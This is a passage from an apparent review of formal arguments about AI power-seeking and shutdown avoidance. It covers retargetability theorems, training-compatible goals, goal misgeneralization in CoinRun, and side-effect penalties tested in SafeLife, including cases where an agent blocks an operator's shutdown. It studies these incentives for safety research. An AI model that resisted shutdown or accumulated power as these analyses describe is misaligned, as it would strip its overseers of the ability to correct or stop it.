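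In the second row, getting *a* with the old desires and getting *a* with the new ones are different outcomes. The two options no longer share any outcomes, so comparing them depends on relabelling. An agent that likes having its desires changed will change them, and if designers produced only agents of that kind, none would keep their desires. The two-thirds share therefore depends on the symmetry that made the three outcomes equally likely to be the best.

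Merging outcomes never destroys literal inclusion. If the agent can get every lottery in Y from X, it still can after we stop distinguishing some of the outcomes, although X may lose whatever extra it offered. Merging can destroy permuted inclusion, for the same reason that merging the two fruits in Pac-Man removed the advantage of survival. Literal inclusion can fail when we split outcomes, because if the outcomes record the agent's choice, two different choices can't lead to the same outcome.

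Gallow calls these detailed decisions "grand world" decisions and argues that they are the relevant ones. An agent that wants to calculate digits of π might prefer not to interrupt its work to take over the world, and a model should not exclude that preference. Tarsney accepts that if agents can care about their own actions, no goal is absolutely convergent, because an agent might be strongly averse to seeking power. He suggests that weak and strict convergence could still hold, since someone who doesn't know the agent's preferences has no more reason to expect it to dislike seeking power than to like it.

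Treating the outcomes as fully independent is also too extreme. A commenter on Gallow's draft of *Instrumental Convergence?* objected that agents should value similar worlds similarly. Suppose the prize determines nearly all of an outcome's value, and a tiny independent part depends on the details. Agents that prefer b keep their desires. Among those that prefer a, the tiny part makes changing desires better for about half, which is about a quarter of all goals. But these agents would gain almost nothing from it, so a small disadvantage to changing would be enough to stop them.

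Another dispute concerns what different outcomes mean to the agent itself. *Will power-seeking AGIs harm human society?* argues that advanced AI systems may represent the world very differently from humans, and that this possibility makes predictions of power-seeking unclear. In Tarsney's terms, we would then know neither the list of outcomes nor their utilities. Literal inclusion would still hold if the system merged some of our categories, but not if it distinguished between outcomes that we treat as the same.

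### The items on Bostrom's list

Bostrom's list of convergent goals contains self-preservation, preservation of one's goals, cognitive enhancement, better technology, and resources. Gallow finds support only for the preservation of goals, and only as a bias in many simple decisions rather than a general rule. The other two biases Gallow finds, toward leaving less to chance and toward having more choices later, are not on Bostrom's list.

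*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* denies that rationality requires even that agents preserve their goals. It argues that an agent that abandons a goal doesn't thereby fail to take a necessary means to any goal it has. Gallow uses a calculation to make the narrower claim that an agent that chooses between the two futures using its present desires will usually do better by keeping those desires.

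For the remaining items, Gallow sees no general bias and some reasons to expect the opposite. An agent that improves its own mind can't easily predict what it will do afterwards, so the improvement may leave more to chance. Keeping a new and disruptive agent running may do the same. Tarsney reaches a more favorable conclusion about survival and information because he assumes they leave the agent's earlier options intact, whereas in a grand world decision those options change.

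In the comments on the draft, Jeremy Gillen objected that Gallow's result about pairs of acts doesn't answer the question when the acts are long plans. Nearly all the best plans might begin by improving technology, even though any two plans are equally likely to be the better one. This can happen at the roulette table, where the safe plan ties with each of the others but most agents still play. Gillen proposed testing an environment with a million time steps in which technology makes every later action more powerful, and expected most agents to invest in technology early.

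Gallow replied that two biases compete in such cases. More plans begin with an action that opens up further choices, but those plans tend to leave more to chance, and it is hard to know which effect is larger. Gillen is right that an even split between plans is not evidence of an even split between first moves. Gallow's negative results therefore mean that random desires alone do not guarantee a bias toward technology or resources in every decision, though there could still be a strong bias in many decisions.

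### What this implies about risk

Tarsney and Gallow both find some truth in instrumental convergence, but they apply different standards to it. Gallow tests Bostrom's claim that existential catastrophe is the default outcome of creating a superintelligence, and concludes that the three biases support that claim weakly at best. A "bias" toward an act only means that its probability is above 1/n when there are n acts, so the act can still be unlikely. For example, people asked for a number up to a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they are unlikely to say either.

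The direction of the biases is also unclear. A world without humans might be more predictable, but the outcome of an attempt to eliminate them would depend on how they responded, which could make the attempt a gamble. Eliminating them might also leave the agent with fewer choices.

Tarsney defends only one premise of the argument for catastrophic risk. He thinks even a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough reason to worry. But he offers no argument that real agents will have anything like random goals, or that aligning them will be difficult. An agent can also have power in his sense without leaving others with less. If a group is ordering pizza and everyone would accept anyone's suggestion, each person can bring about any result, so they all have absolute power. Conflict arises when agents want different things and won't defer to one another.

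Thorstad builds on Gallow's work and is the most skeptical of the three. He points out that Bostrom, in his definition, goes from saying that something would help agents achieve their goals to saying that they are likely to pursue it. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Gallow makes the same point about becoming a billionaire, which would be useful but isn't worth the time it takes.

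Thorstad also objects to inferring likely behavior from the number of bad outcomes. Someone who could help an old lady across the street could also rob, blackmail or murder her. Listing more crimes increases the number of relabelled goals that favor a crime, but hardly makes the person more likely to commit one. This objection applies to permuted inclusion, which relies on relabelled goals, but not to literal inclusion, which holds for the goal the agent actually has. But literal inclusion only shows that gaining options doesn't leave an agent worse off when it sacrifices nothing to get them. What it would sacrifice for them depends on its utilities.

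All three therefore require more knowledge about the goals that real systems will have. Gallow calls for empirical work on whether future AI systems will have desires and, if so, what those desires will be. A commenter on the draft argued that the only non-arbitrary way to weight possible goals is by how likely the actual training procedure is to produce them.

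## Rewards for collecting items, and the goals that training produces

Even if we knew how likely training was to produce each goal, we would still need to know how well the trained agent pursues it. Most of the results so far assume that the agent finds the best possible plan. Turner and Tadepalli need only the weaker assumption that changing the goal can redirect the agent's choice, a property they call retargetability.

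### Decision rules that a new goal can redirect

A decision rule takes a parameter, usually a utility function, and gives each option a probability. Let A be a smaller set of options and B a larger one. The rule is retargetable n times from A to B if there are n ways to reshuffle the parameter that meet these conditions:

- If the rule makes A more likely than B, then after any of the n reshufflings it makes B more likely than A.
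- The reshuffled parameters are themselves plausible.
- Two different reshufflings never turn parameters that favor A into the same new parameter.

In every orbit, the parameters that make B more likely than A then outnumber those that do the opposite by at least n to 1. The proof uses the same counting argument as the n/(n+1) bound and doesn't assume optimality. The parameter doesn't have to be a goal. For example, if a Pac-Man agent has a dial with six settings, and it dies at setting 1 and survives at the other five, the agent is retargetable five times.

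For agents that do have utility functions, there is a simple test. Suppose that B contains n copies of A and that the rule responds only to the expected utilities of the options, not to which outcomes those utilities belong to. The rule is then retargetable n times. To see why, let A′ be one of the copies. Write p for the rule's probabilities before the utilities of A and A′ are exchanged, and q for its probabilities afterwards. If the rule favored A before the exchange, then

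q(B) ≥ q(A′) = p(A) > p(B) ≥ p(A′) = q(A),

so it favors B afterwards.

Many rules pass this test. In the Pac-Man example, suppose the three endings have utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order. A Boltzmann chooser picks each ending with probability proportional to e^(utility/T), where the "temperature" T sets how random its choices are. A satisficer picks at random among the endings whose utility reaches a threshold.

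| Rule | Chance of dying if death is worth 10 | If worth 5 | If worth 0 | Arrangements where survival is more likely / equally likely / less likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the best ending | 100% | 0% | 0% | 4 / 0 / 2 |
| Picks the worst ending | 0% | 0% | 100% | 4 / 0 / 2 |
| Boltzmann, T = 1 | 99.3% | 0.7% | under 0.01% | 4 / 0 / 2 |
| Satisficer, threshold 3 | 50% | 50% | 0% | 2 / 4 / 0 |
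| Picks any ending at random | 33% | 33% | 33% | 6 / 0 / 0 |

An agent that minimizes utility tends to survive for the same reason as one that maximizes it, since death has the lowest utility in only a third of the arrangements. Turner and Tadepalli write that two thirds of the arrangements strictly favor survival under each of the first four rules. For the satisficer, only one third strictly favor survival and the rest are ties. The satisficer still satisfies the theorem, because no arrangement makes it more likely to die than to survive.

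The theorem also covers agents that sample a few options and take the best, and quantilizers, which choose at random from the top-scoring fraction of options.

In the last row of the table, the utilities have no effect, and survival is more likely only because two of the three endings involve it. Similarly, when T is above about 10.4, the Boltzmann chooser is more likely to survive than die in all six arrangements, even the two that make death the best ending. This tendency to survive doesn't come from the agent's utilities. It also requires the agent to choose randomly among endings rather than among button presses. Turner and Tadepalli compare this to the difference between driving to a random destination and turning the steering wheel at random.

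Rules that treat one outcome as a default can fail the test. Suppose an agent accepts death unless some fruit is worth at least 6 more than death. With the same utilities, it survives only when death is worth 0, so it dies in four of the six arrangements. Swapping the utilities of death and a fruit doesn't always change its choice, because the rule treats death as the default whatever its utility.

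### Leaving the first room

Montezuma's Revenge is an Atari adventure game in which the player explores a temple full of traps and collects keys, swords, torches and amulets. It is hard for learning agents because points are rare. The player starts in a room with a ladder and a key, and needs the key to open a door. Turner and Tadepalli ask how often an agent would leave this room under different kinds of reward.

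The analysis begins with the agent's first action, which can be up, down, left, right or jump. A simple learning agent tries these actions over 100 rounds, then settles on the one that has given the best rewards. If it explores at random a tenth of the time, its chance of finding the best action is at least 92%, by the paper's bound. That is enough to make the agent retargetable four times, from any one action to each of the other four.

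When the reward depends only on an agent's first action, most goals can favor an action that kills it. Suppose the agent has five possible first actions, and all of them except going down are fatal. If the five rewards are independent draws from the same distribution, a fatal action is best for four fifths of goals. If the reward instead depends on where the agent ends up, most goals favor going down. To predict survival, we therefore need to know what a procedure's rewards depend on, as well as whether it is retargetable.

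For longer-term behavior, the reward depends on the screen after 1,000 steps, and every screen can have its own value. Turner and Tadepalli divide the possible final screens into two groups, those the agent can see only if it has left the first room and the rest. If the first group is at least n times as large as the second, then for at least n/(n+1) of the goals in every orbit, an agent that maximizes this reward leaves that room.

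With 1,000 outside screens and 300 inside ones, for example, three full copies of the inside set fit outside, so n is 3 and the guaranteed share is 3/4. If the values are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, an outside screen is best for 1,000/1,300 of goals, or about 77%. The share of agents that leave could be higher, because an agent may leave, come back and finish on a screen it could have seen without leaving.

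Without counting the screens, Turner and Tadepalli argue that the outside group must be far larger because it includes more rooms, more point totals and more combinations of items. Their argument seems safe, but the goals are as arbitrary as those over observation histories. Turner and Tadepalli note that a typical reward function of this kind would look like random noise to a human.

### Weights on four items

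A more realistic reward depends only on the items that the agent holds at the end, with one weight for each of the four kinds. Thousands of screens then reduce to a few inventories. If the agent stays in the first room, it can finish with a key or with nothing. If it leaves, it can finish with nothing or with just one of a sword, a torch or an amulet. Swapping the weight on keys with the weight on any of the other three items gives a copy of the staying outcomes among the leaving outcomes. There are three such copies, so the guaranteed share is three quarters.

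Turner and Tadepalli state this result for all possible weights, but their proof ends with a claim about positive weights only. If all the weights are positive, three quarters is probably too low. In a version where the agent can explore only three more rooms, they list "a sword and a key" among the inventories it can finish with. Under any positive weights, a sword and a key are worth more than a key alone, so leaving is best for every such goal.

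The signs matter here much as they did in the gridworlds. With only keys and swords to consider, there are four cases:

| Weight on keys | Weight on swords | Best final inventory | Does the agent have to leave? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | Key and sword | Yes |
| Negative | Positive | Sword | Yes |
| Positive | Negative | Key | No |
| Negative | Negative | Nothing | No |

The agent has to leave exactly when the weight on swords is positive. This is true for every goal if designers always give items positive weights, and for half of goals if they choose each sign by flipping a coin. If torches and amulets are also available and the agent can carry everything together, it has to leave for at least 7/8 of goals with coin-flip signs, because at least one of the three outside items has a positive weight in 7/8 of the sign combinations.

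When all the weights are negative, an ideal agent that chooses at random among the best final screens would usually still leave the first room, since most screens that show an empty inventory are outside it. A trained agent would probably stay, because leaving never earns it a reward. For the same reason, Turner and Tadepalli exclude the case where all the weights are zero. Reshuffling four zeros gives four zeros, so if an agent stays put without a reward signal, no reshuffling will make it leave.

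### What the training algorithm can find

Positive weights on items have no effect on training if the algorithm never finds the items. DQN, an algorithm that became known in 2015 for learning Atari games from the screen, scored zero in Montezuma's Revenge and never picked up even the first key. Changing the weights on the items makes no difference, because every reward DQN receives in training is still zero. It therefore stays in the first room under every goal of this kind.

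Go-Explore, the algorithm that solved the game, records how to return to places it has found and explores further from there. Turner and Tadepalli expect it to be much more retargetable, because it can discover most of the available inventories and learn how to obtain whichever one scores highest under the weights.

They call their treatment of the game semi-formal, and they trained no agents for it. They infer their conclusion about DQN from its published score. This inference is sound as long as the reward depends only on items, since an agent that never reaches an item can't be affected by the reward for it. Their conclusion about Go-Explore is a reasonable expectation, but they didn't test it.

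Turner and Tadepalli conclude from this contrast that better training algorithms are more retargetable. People want algorithms that can train agents for many tasks, which requires producing different behavior when the reward changes. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 for staying in the initial state and nothing otherwise. Any reasonable algorithm will train it to stay. If we move that reward to the end of the game, a weak algorithm will fail, while a strong one will produce an agent that finishes the game. They therefore argued in 2022 that agents of the time were harmless because they could not learn complicated plans for staying active, not because such plans wouldn't have served their goals.

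The argument about capability is convincing, but a retargetable algorithm, one that can train an agent to pursue any outcome, can also train it to accept shutdown. As capability grows, the options in the environment start to affect what trained agents do. Whether the agents keep those options open still depends on which rewards people choose. Turner and Tadepalli accept that their results do not prove that anyone will build an agent that seeks power over the world. They list cases where the results give no cause for concern, including agents whose goals match human interests and agents that are retargetable only over immediate actions.

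### Which reshuffled goals someone could specify

The second condition for retargetability is that the exchanged goals are plausible, which depends on what designers would specify. Turner explored this condition with two video games.

In the strategy game StarCraft II, players gather resources, build armies and fight. Turner imagines training an agent against a fixed opponent, with a reward equal to a weighted sum of the resources the agent holds at the end. If all the weights are zero, training changes nothing, and the agent loses quickly to any reasonable opponent. If all are negative, the agent learns to get rid of its resources and then has no reason to avoid losing. If at least one weight is positive, it learns to gather as much of that resource as it can, which requires it to survive.

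The Minecraft example has only two weights. The reward is

a × (iron ore) + b × (coal),

counting what is in chests within 100 blocks of the starting point after two in-game days. The orbit of a goal has at most two members, (a, b) and (b, a). If either weight is positive and the training is good enough, the agent has to stay alive to fill the chests, and this is equally true after the swap. No goal with a positive weight favors an early death, so there are no exchanged goals to check. If the weights are −2 and −1, swapping them gives −1 and −2, and the agent still has no reason to store anything. In both cases the orbit is uniform, so the prediction comes entirely from the signs that designers would plausibly choose.

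If every state had its own reward, there would be many more goals, and most would be very strange. One might reward having exactly 17 pieces of ore in a chest but not 16 or 18. Turner considers most such reshufflings implausible because they follow no simple rule that a designer could base on observed features. This makes the condition hard to satisfy for rewards on raw states, but it is much easier to satisfy for weights on features.

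Adding plausible goals can help or hurt the argument. It helps if the new goal is the exchanged version of one already in the set. But if the new goal favors A, its own exchanged versions must also be plausible. Suppose designers often want their agents to shut down when a task is finished, but nobody would specify the exchanged goals, which give the same reward for some random activity instead. Then the guarantee fails, even though most goals one could write down still favor staying on.

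A commenter objected to the claim about negative weights in StarCraft. An agent that wants to finish with few resources may still have reason to attack its opponent, since the opponent could interfere with its attempts to get rid of resources. For example, if the opponent can force 100 minerals on the agent in the last minute, the agent's best plan may be to gather resources, build an army, disable the opponent and only then spend everything. The reward depends only on what the agent holds at the end, so holding more earlier doesn't reduce it. If both players start with large stockpiles, they could end up racing to gather resources. The commenter compared this to losing chess, in which players try to lose their pieces but, as far as the commenter remembered, often make normal-looking moves early on.

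Turner replied that he had assumed a fixed opponent and the standard game, in which players start with few resources and can spend them on a unit or two. He agreed that the incentives depend on the game, and said he had not meant to make a general claim about negative weights.

The commenter's point applies well beyond StarCraft. A negative weight on resources removes one reason to gather them, but the agent can also use resources to control everything else that affects the final total. If the feature map covers only the end of the game, the agent is free to do anything before then. We can therefore tell from the signs of the weights which final totals are best, but we need to know how the game works to see which plans lead to them.

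### Goals that fit the training

So far, the parameter has been the reward that designers give to the training algorithm. Designers know this reward, but they don't know which goal the agent learned from it, and the learned goal is what matters when the agent meets a new situation.

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, hold the training reward fixed and reshuffle only the rewards that training leaves undetermined. They assume that the agent learns a reward function as its goal, which may differ from the training reward. A goal is training-compatible if, in every state visited during training, the trained agent's action has the highest expected reward under that goal.

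One example is CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent gets a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the end of the level, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end of the level" were both training-compatible goals. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin somewhere else, the agent ignored it and ran to the end. This is called goal misgeneralization, in which an agent competently pursues the wrong goal in a new situation even though its training rewards were correct.

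Now suppose that the agent finds itself in a new state where one action shuts it down. Krakovna and Kramar assume that

- neither this state nor the shutdown state came up in training;
- no state from training is reachable from the new state;
- the numbers of states and actions are finite;
- all rewards are zero or higher;
- the agent gives enough weight to later rewards.

In their model, the agent receives the reward for shutdown only once, whereas at the junction it received that reward forever. A recurrent state is one that the agent can keep returning to. Let V be the expected discounted number of visits the agent can make to such a state, where a visit on the very next step has weight 1. If V is greater than 1, the state can replace shutdown.

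The proof exchanges the reward for shutdown, s, with the reward for the recurrent state, r. If shutdown is best before the exchange, then s ≥ rV, so s is greater than r (leaving aside goals where both are zero). After the exchange, visiting the recurrent state is worth at least sV, which is more than s and therefore more than r, the new reward for shutdown, so the agent avoids shutdown. With n such recurrent states there are n different exchanges, so at least n/(n+1) of the training-compatible goals in every orbit favor avoiding shutdown, counting ties as avoiding shutdown.

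The number of states that qualify depends on the discount rate. If the agent can reach a state in k steps and then stay there, V = γᵏ⁻¹/(1 − γ). This is greater than 1 for states up to 22 steps away when γ = 0.9, and up to 459 steps away when γ = 0.99.

Krakovna and Kramar also assume that training picks a goal uniformly at random from the compatible set, which lets them treat the share of goals as a probability. They call these simplifying assumptions and ask for work on how likely they are to hold.

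### How much the assumptions contribute

The theorem depends heavily on the assumption that rewards are never negative. Suppose the only alternative to shutdown is a state where the agent can stay from the next step onward, and γ = 0.99, so V is 100. If the two rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, shutdown is better only if its reward is more than 100 times the other, which happens for one goal in 200. The theorem guarantees only that staying on is at least as good as shutdown for half of the goals. But if both rewards are uniform between −1 and 0, shutdown is better for 199 goals in 200, because it ends the losses.

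Behavior in training may not show which of these situations applies. If every training episode has the same length, adding a constant to all rewards changes the value of every policy by the same amount. An agent with rewards around 1 and an agent with rewards around −1 can therefore behave identically in training but make opposite choices when shutdown first becomes possible.

There is another gap in Krakovna and Kramar's argument that reshuffling the rewards of unvisited states keeps a goal compatible with training because those rewards don't affect what the agent received. If "highest expected reward" includes rewards further in the future, the rewards of unvisited states can affect which actions were best. Imagine a robot that trained in an office and never used an unlocked door to the street. If its goal had included a huge reward for reaching some spot in the street, walking out would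 have been the best action, so its behavior in training rules that goal out. The argument works if the unvisited states also can't be reached from the training states, as when the robot trains in a sealed building or each CoinRun level is separate.

When a goal depends on features, the result changes again, because training constrains weights that also apply in new situations. Suppose a goal in CoinRun gives weight c to the coin and weight e to the end of the level. In training, the coin is always at the end, so training establishes only that c + e is positive. In a new level where they are apart, the agent can go to the coin, go to the end or shut down. If shutdown has neither feature, its value is zero. At least one of c and e must be positive, so no goal compatible with training makes shutdown the best option.

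Now let shutdown be a third feature, with a weight s that training never affected. If the three weights are 3, 2 and 1 in some order, all six arrangements are compatible, and shutdown is best in two. If they are 3, 1 and −2, only the four arrangements with a positive c + e are compatible, and shutdown is best in none of them. In general, shutdown is strictly best for at most a third of the compatible goals in any orbit. This is because when s is the largest weight, exchanging it with either c or e increases c + e, so both of the resulting goals are also compatible.

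This small example is more favorable to the theorem than one might expect. Training removes some goals from the orbit, but it removes goals that favor shutdown at least as readily as goals that don't, because it selects for agents that try to reach something. If training had also taught the agent to shut down on request, the shutdown state would no longer be new, and Krakovna and Kramar's theorem would not apply.

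The assumption of a uniform draw is the hardest to defend. If training drew an independent reward for every unvisited state, agents in new CoinRun levels should do all sorts of unrelated things. The agent that Langosco and colleagues tested instead ran to where the coin used to be, extending a simple pattern from its training. To predict whether agents will avoid shutdown, we would need to know which patterns training tends to extend, and we can't learn that by counting compatible goals.

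### Motivational inertness

Thorstad makes this complaint more broadly, calling claims about reshuffled values "motivationally inert", meaning that they are little help in predicting how an agent will behave. The original model includes no training or learning of values, so it gives no reason to think that slightly different training could easily have produced the reshuffled values.

He doubts that a different upbringing could easily have made him prefer robbing an old lady to helping her. He thinks the same of an intelligent agent that can learn values, even imperfectly, and that trains in reasonably good, even if imperfect, environments. He expects many of his remarks to apply to later theorems in the same tradition, including Krakovna and Kramar's.

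Their theorem answers part of Thorstad's objection. When two goals differ only in states that never affect training, they produce the same behavior throughout training, so the training data can't have made the agent learn one rather than the other. In Thorstad's example, by contrast, nearly everything in a normal upbringing bears on whether to rob people. The theorem doesn't answer the rest of his objection, which is that a learner may reliably generalize in one direction even where the data allow many. The uniform draw assumes that it doesn't.

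Thorstad gives reasons to expect good generalization. He discusses an agent trained to open chests with keys, which collected keys and ignored the chests in places where keys were plentiful. He considers this a mistake of very simple systems and expects such errors to become rarer as agents train on a wider range of situations. He also asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible. When he asked whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up the research, it refused and gave moral reasons.

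Under the theorem, wider training helps because it leaves fewer states unvisited. The conversation with GPT-4o is weaker evidence because it shows only that the model can recognize a terrible plan when a user describes one. It doesn't show what an agent would do midway through a long task when nobody has asked it about its plan.

*The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) gives an argument for expecting shutdown avoidance that doesn't use reshuffled goals. It considers an agent that treats its goal as settled and needs to keep operating to achieve it. If humans might shut the agent down or change its goal, the expected achievement of that goal is lower, so the agent has some reason to make human intervention less likely, whatever else it wants. Thorstad's objection doesn't apply to this argument because it concerns the agent's actual goal.

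But Clark's conclusion depends heavily on his premises, which exclude goals that depend on the welfare of the people who can intervene, agents that value human correction, and agents with incomplete preferences, such as those that some designers would train to be neutral about shutdown. Whether real agents meet these premises depends on what training produces. Clark also accepts that his argument gives the direction of the incentive but not its size, so it doesn't predict what an agent will do.

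### Reward as a training signal

Turner doubts that a reward function is a goal at all. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), he argues that reward is better understood as something that shapes an agent during training. For example, rewarding a robot for picking up trash strengthens the computations that led it to recognize trash, look for it and put it away. The robot may end up caring about trash, tidy rooms or nothing in particular. According to Turner, deep reinforcement learning agents will not come to value the reward signal itself as their main goal. He also denies that a reward function is a kind of utility function, because its role is to change the network, not to rank outcomes.

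If Turner is right, counting reward functions is not the same as counting goals, because an even spread of reward functions could produce a very uneven spread of learned goals, or agents with no stable goals. Some people reject his view, at least for current systems. One commenter argued that it holds only for a narrow and largely obsolete class of learning agents, and that language models do optimize for reward.

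Turner had already heard a related criticism from another researcher, who told him that thinking about optimal policies was misguided because the best policy for anything like the real world would be absurdly complex and require infinite computation. The goals that agents learn might also be very different from reward functions. Neural networks might be good at learning rules of conduct but bad at learning to plan. A network that starts with random connections and trains on a random reward would probably get stuck early and never form anything like a goal.

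At the time, Turner answered that a simplified model is a reasonable place to start, and that an agent doesn't have to be optimal to notice that shutdown is bad for most goals, since people can see this too. He later wrote that he had been "very wrong" to disagree, and that his failure to listen had made his work much less useful. He still thought the theorems were interesting, but as results about goals that an agent represents internally and plans with, not about optimal policies for a reward function.

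In 2023 he added nearly the same warning to his post about features as to his explainer. But he made a partial exception for the work on retargetability, which he said had moved away from optimal policies and treated reward more realistically.

That exception seems fair. Retargetability requires only that different rewards lead to different behavior, by any mechanism. Turner and Tadepalli note in a footnote that reward may not describe a trained agent's goals. They suggest that different rewards would give agents different internal goals, but label this as speculation. However, the theorem also requires that exchanging two rewards move the agent from one set of outcomes to the other, and this could fail when the learned goal differs from the reward. For example, the CoinRun agent had learned to run to the end of the level. In levels where the coin is always at the end, it would behave the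 same way whether the designers had rewarded reaching the coin or reaching the end.

### What an experiment would have to vary

Clark describes Krakovna and Kramar's result as "analytic, not experimental", and leaves open whether the most advanced trained systems represent shutdown as undesirable. The measurements of power-seeking he cites come from trained or simulated agents in gridworld-scale environments.

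To test the role of features directly, researchers would have to keep the environment and training algorithm fixed, change only what the reward depends on, and record how often the trained agents keep their options open. Montezuma's Revenge would suit this test because the predictions differ so much. DQN agents should stay in the first room whatever the weights on the items are. Agents that explore as well as Go-Explore should leave when swords have a positive weight, and should have no need to leave when only keys do. If the goals that agents learn follow the rewards only loosely, some agents trained on keys alone will leave anyway, and some trained on swords will keep collecting keys when a new level offers both.

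## Two designs that choose features to limit option-preserving behaviour

Whether an agent keeps its options open depends on the features its goal depends on, so a designer can try to limit this behaviour by choosing those features. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) introduced a method, attainable utility preservation, that does this with a penalty. The agent keeps its ordinary task but loses reward whenever an action changes how well it could achieve certain other goals.

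The original purpose was to prevent side effects. A designer can reward a factory robot for assembling widgets but can't list everything it should leave intact. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, assume that some reward function accounts for every side effect, including spilled paint and injured workers, although nobody can write it down. They hope an agent that stays able to achieve other goals will also stay able to optimize this reward function.

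### The penalty

The agent maximizes the adjusted reward

R′(s, a) = R(s, a) − (λ/N) Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|.

Here R is the reward for the task, ∅ is the action of doing nothing for one step, and the sum runs over N auxiliary goals. Qᵢ(s, a) is the discounted reward the agent could get under auxiliary goal i if it took action a in state s and then acted optimally for that goal. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty.

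Take the gridworld with the three shapes, and suppose that each of three auxiliary goals gives a reward of 1 per step on one shape. With γ = 0.9, the attainable values from the start are:

| Auxiliary goal | Wait one step | Go left | Go right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle | 8.1 | 9 | 0 |
| Circle | 8.1 | 0 | 9 |
| Star | 8.1 | 0 | 9 |
| Average change compared with waiting | 0 | 5.7 | 3.3 |

Both moves are costly because the agent can't go back. Going right costs less, since it gives up one shape instead of two.

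The penalty counts gains as well as losses. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) notes that this helps avoid giving the agent a reason to preserve particular capabilities. Counting gains also limits how much power the agent can acquire. The average of the absolute changes is at least as large as the size of the change in the average, so an action with a low penalty leaves the agent's average attainable value over the auxiliary goals close to what it would have been if the agent had waited.

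Reversible actions incur little penalty. If the agent can get from either of two states to the other within k steps, its attainable value under any rewards between 0 and 1 differs between them by at most (1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.97, this limits the penalty to 2.9 for a change that takes three steps to reverse, compared with 33.3 for an irreversible change, both before multiplying by λ.

Because the penalty compares each action with doing nothing, it can discourage the agent from either resisting shutdown or complying with it, depending on who carries out the shutdown. Suppose the auxiliary goals are worth 8 on average while the agent is running and 0 after it shuts down. If an operator is about to switch the agent off, doing nothing leads to 0, so blocking the switch incurs a penalty of 8λ. The agent will still block it if continuing the task is worth more than 8λ to it. If the operator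 instead asks the agent to switch itself off, doing nothing preserves the 8, so complying incurs the 8λ penalty.

### The SafeLife experiment

The first tests used gridworlds with a few dozen states, where the auxiliary goals could give random rewards to individual states. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) presented a much harder test and concluded that the method needed more research before being applied to large, changing environments. SafeLife is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which the cells of a grid live or die depending on how many of their neighbors are alive. An agent walks around the grid, creating and destroying cells. It can disturb a moving pattern just by approaching, because cells next to the agent neither come to life nor die.

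Turner and colleagues trained agents on four SafeLife tasks. Three rewarded the agent for creating gray cells in marked areas, and one rewarded it for removing red cells. The side effect was damage to green cells, which had no effect on the reward. The side-effect score compares the green cells at the end of an episode with where they would have been if the agent had never acted. It is 0 if the agent disturbs nothing and rises by about 4 for each pattern it disturbs.

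The environment had billions of states, so an agent could not realistically learn the attainable values for a reward that was random in each state. Instead, the agent explored at random for 100,000 steps to collect screens for training an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress its input and reconstruct it. The autoencoder compressed each screen to a single number, which served as the only auxiliary reward. The agent then spent a million steps learning the attainable values for this reward and usually 3.9 million learning its task with the penalty.

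The table compares it with an agent that used the same learning algorithm, PPO, without a penalty:

| Task | Reward compared with no penalty | Side effects compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Create gray cells | Higher | 28% |
| Create gray cells, with more green cells around | Lower | 63% |
| Create gray cells, with yellow cells appearing at random | 111% | 39% |
| Remove red cells | About equal | About 75% |

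DQN, which also had no penalty, learned the first task more slowly than the penalized agent but eventually got more reward. DQN did very badly when yellow cells appeared at random.

A simpler method penalised the agent for every cell that differed from the start of the episode. Agents using it caused fewer side effects than agents using attainable utility preservation on the second and fourth tasks, but they earned less reward on every task and usually none on the third. The number of changed cells nearly matches the side-effect score when nothing moves by itself, but it is a poor measure of side effects when the grid keeps changing.

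The researchers also replaced the autoencoder with a random weighted sum of the pixels in a shrunken screen. This removed 48% of the side effects on the third task but had little effect on the others, so the autoencoder's learned features seem to have mattered.

More features and more goals did not improve the results. On the first task, compressing each screen to 4, 16 or 64 numbers usually increased side effects, presumably because the agent learned the attainable values less well. One auxiliary goal worked well, while four or eight worked poorly. This surprised the researchers, because in one of the earlier gridworlds the agent had needed about five. Strengthening the penalty made the agent more cautious until it stopped moving.

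Turner and colleagues suspect that destroying a pattern lowers the attainable value of most goals, which would let one goal represent many. They also suspect that the penalty happened to guide the agent toward its task, which could explain the higher rewards but not the reduced damage. They did not test either idea directly.

### What the penalty leaves unprotected

If the auxiliary goals are weighted sums of features, the attainable value for weights w is the largest w·v among the feature totals v that the agent can still produce. An action that leaves this set of totals unchanged has no penalty, regardless of the weights or the number of auxiliary goals. If the features in the shape gridworld register only triangles, going left has a penalty of only 0.9λ. This penalty comes from reaching the triangle a step sooner, and losing the circle and the star adds nothing to it.

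In SafeLife, the researchers shrank each screen and converted it to grayscale before compressing it, so cells of different colors but equal brightness produced the same input. The penalty protected green patterns to the extent that destroying them changed the compressed image and what the agent could do with it. The method did not otherwise treat green cells as important. Filan's question about the gas and its molecules was about this method.

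The penalty also measures only the agent's own abilities, as *Be Considerate* (2021) points out. If a robot locks a door that it can open but its owner can't, the robot's attainable values hardly change. Better features for the robot's goals would not solve this, because the lost ability is the owner's.

The features may also stop working in new situations. The attainable values stayed fixed while the SafeLife agent learned its task, and the researchers usually tested agents in their training environments. Side effects tended to increase with the number of training environments. But even when every episode took place in a new environment, agents caused fewer side effects with any version of the penalty tested than with no penalty. This is some evidence of generalization, though only to new grids made of familiar cells.

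*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, a more recent paper, tries to make the strength of the penalty less arbitrary. It argues that the original method requires optimal values for every auxiliary goal, gives no principled way to choose λ, and guarantees nothing about how often the agent will do harm. Its own method allows any scoring function in place of attainable values and adjusts λ during operation. This yields a guarantee about the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes, but someone still has to decide which outcomes count.

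### Preferences only between trajectories of the same length

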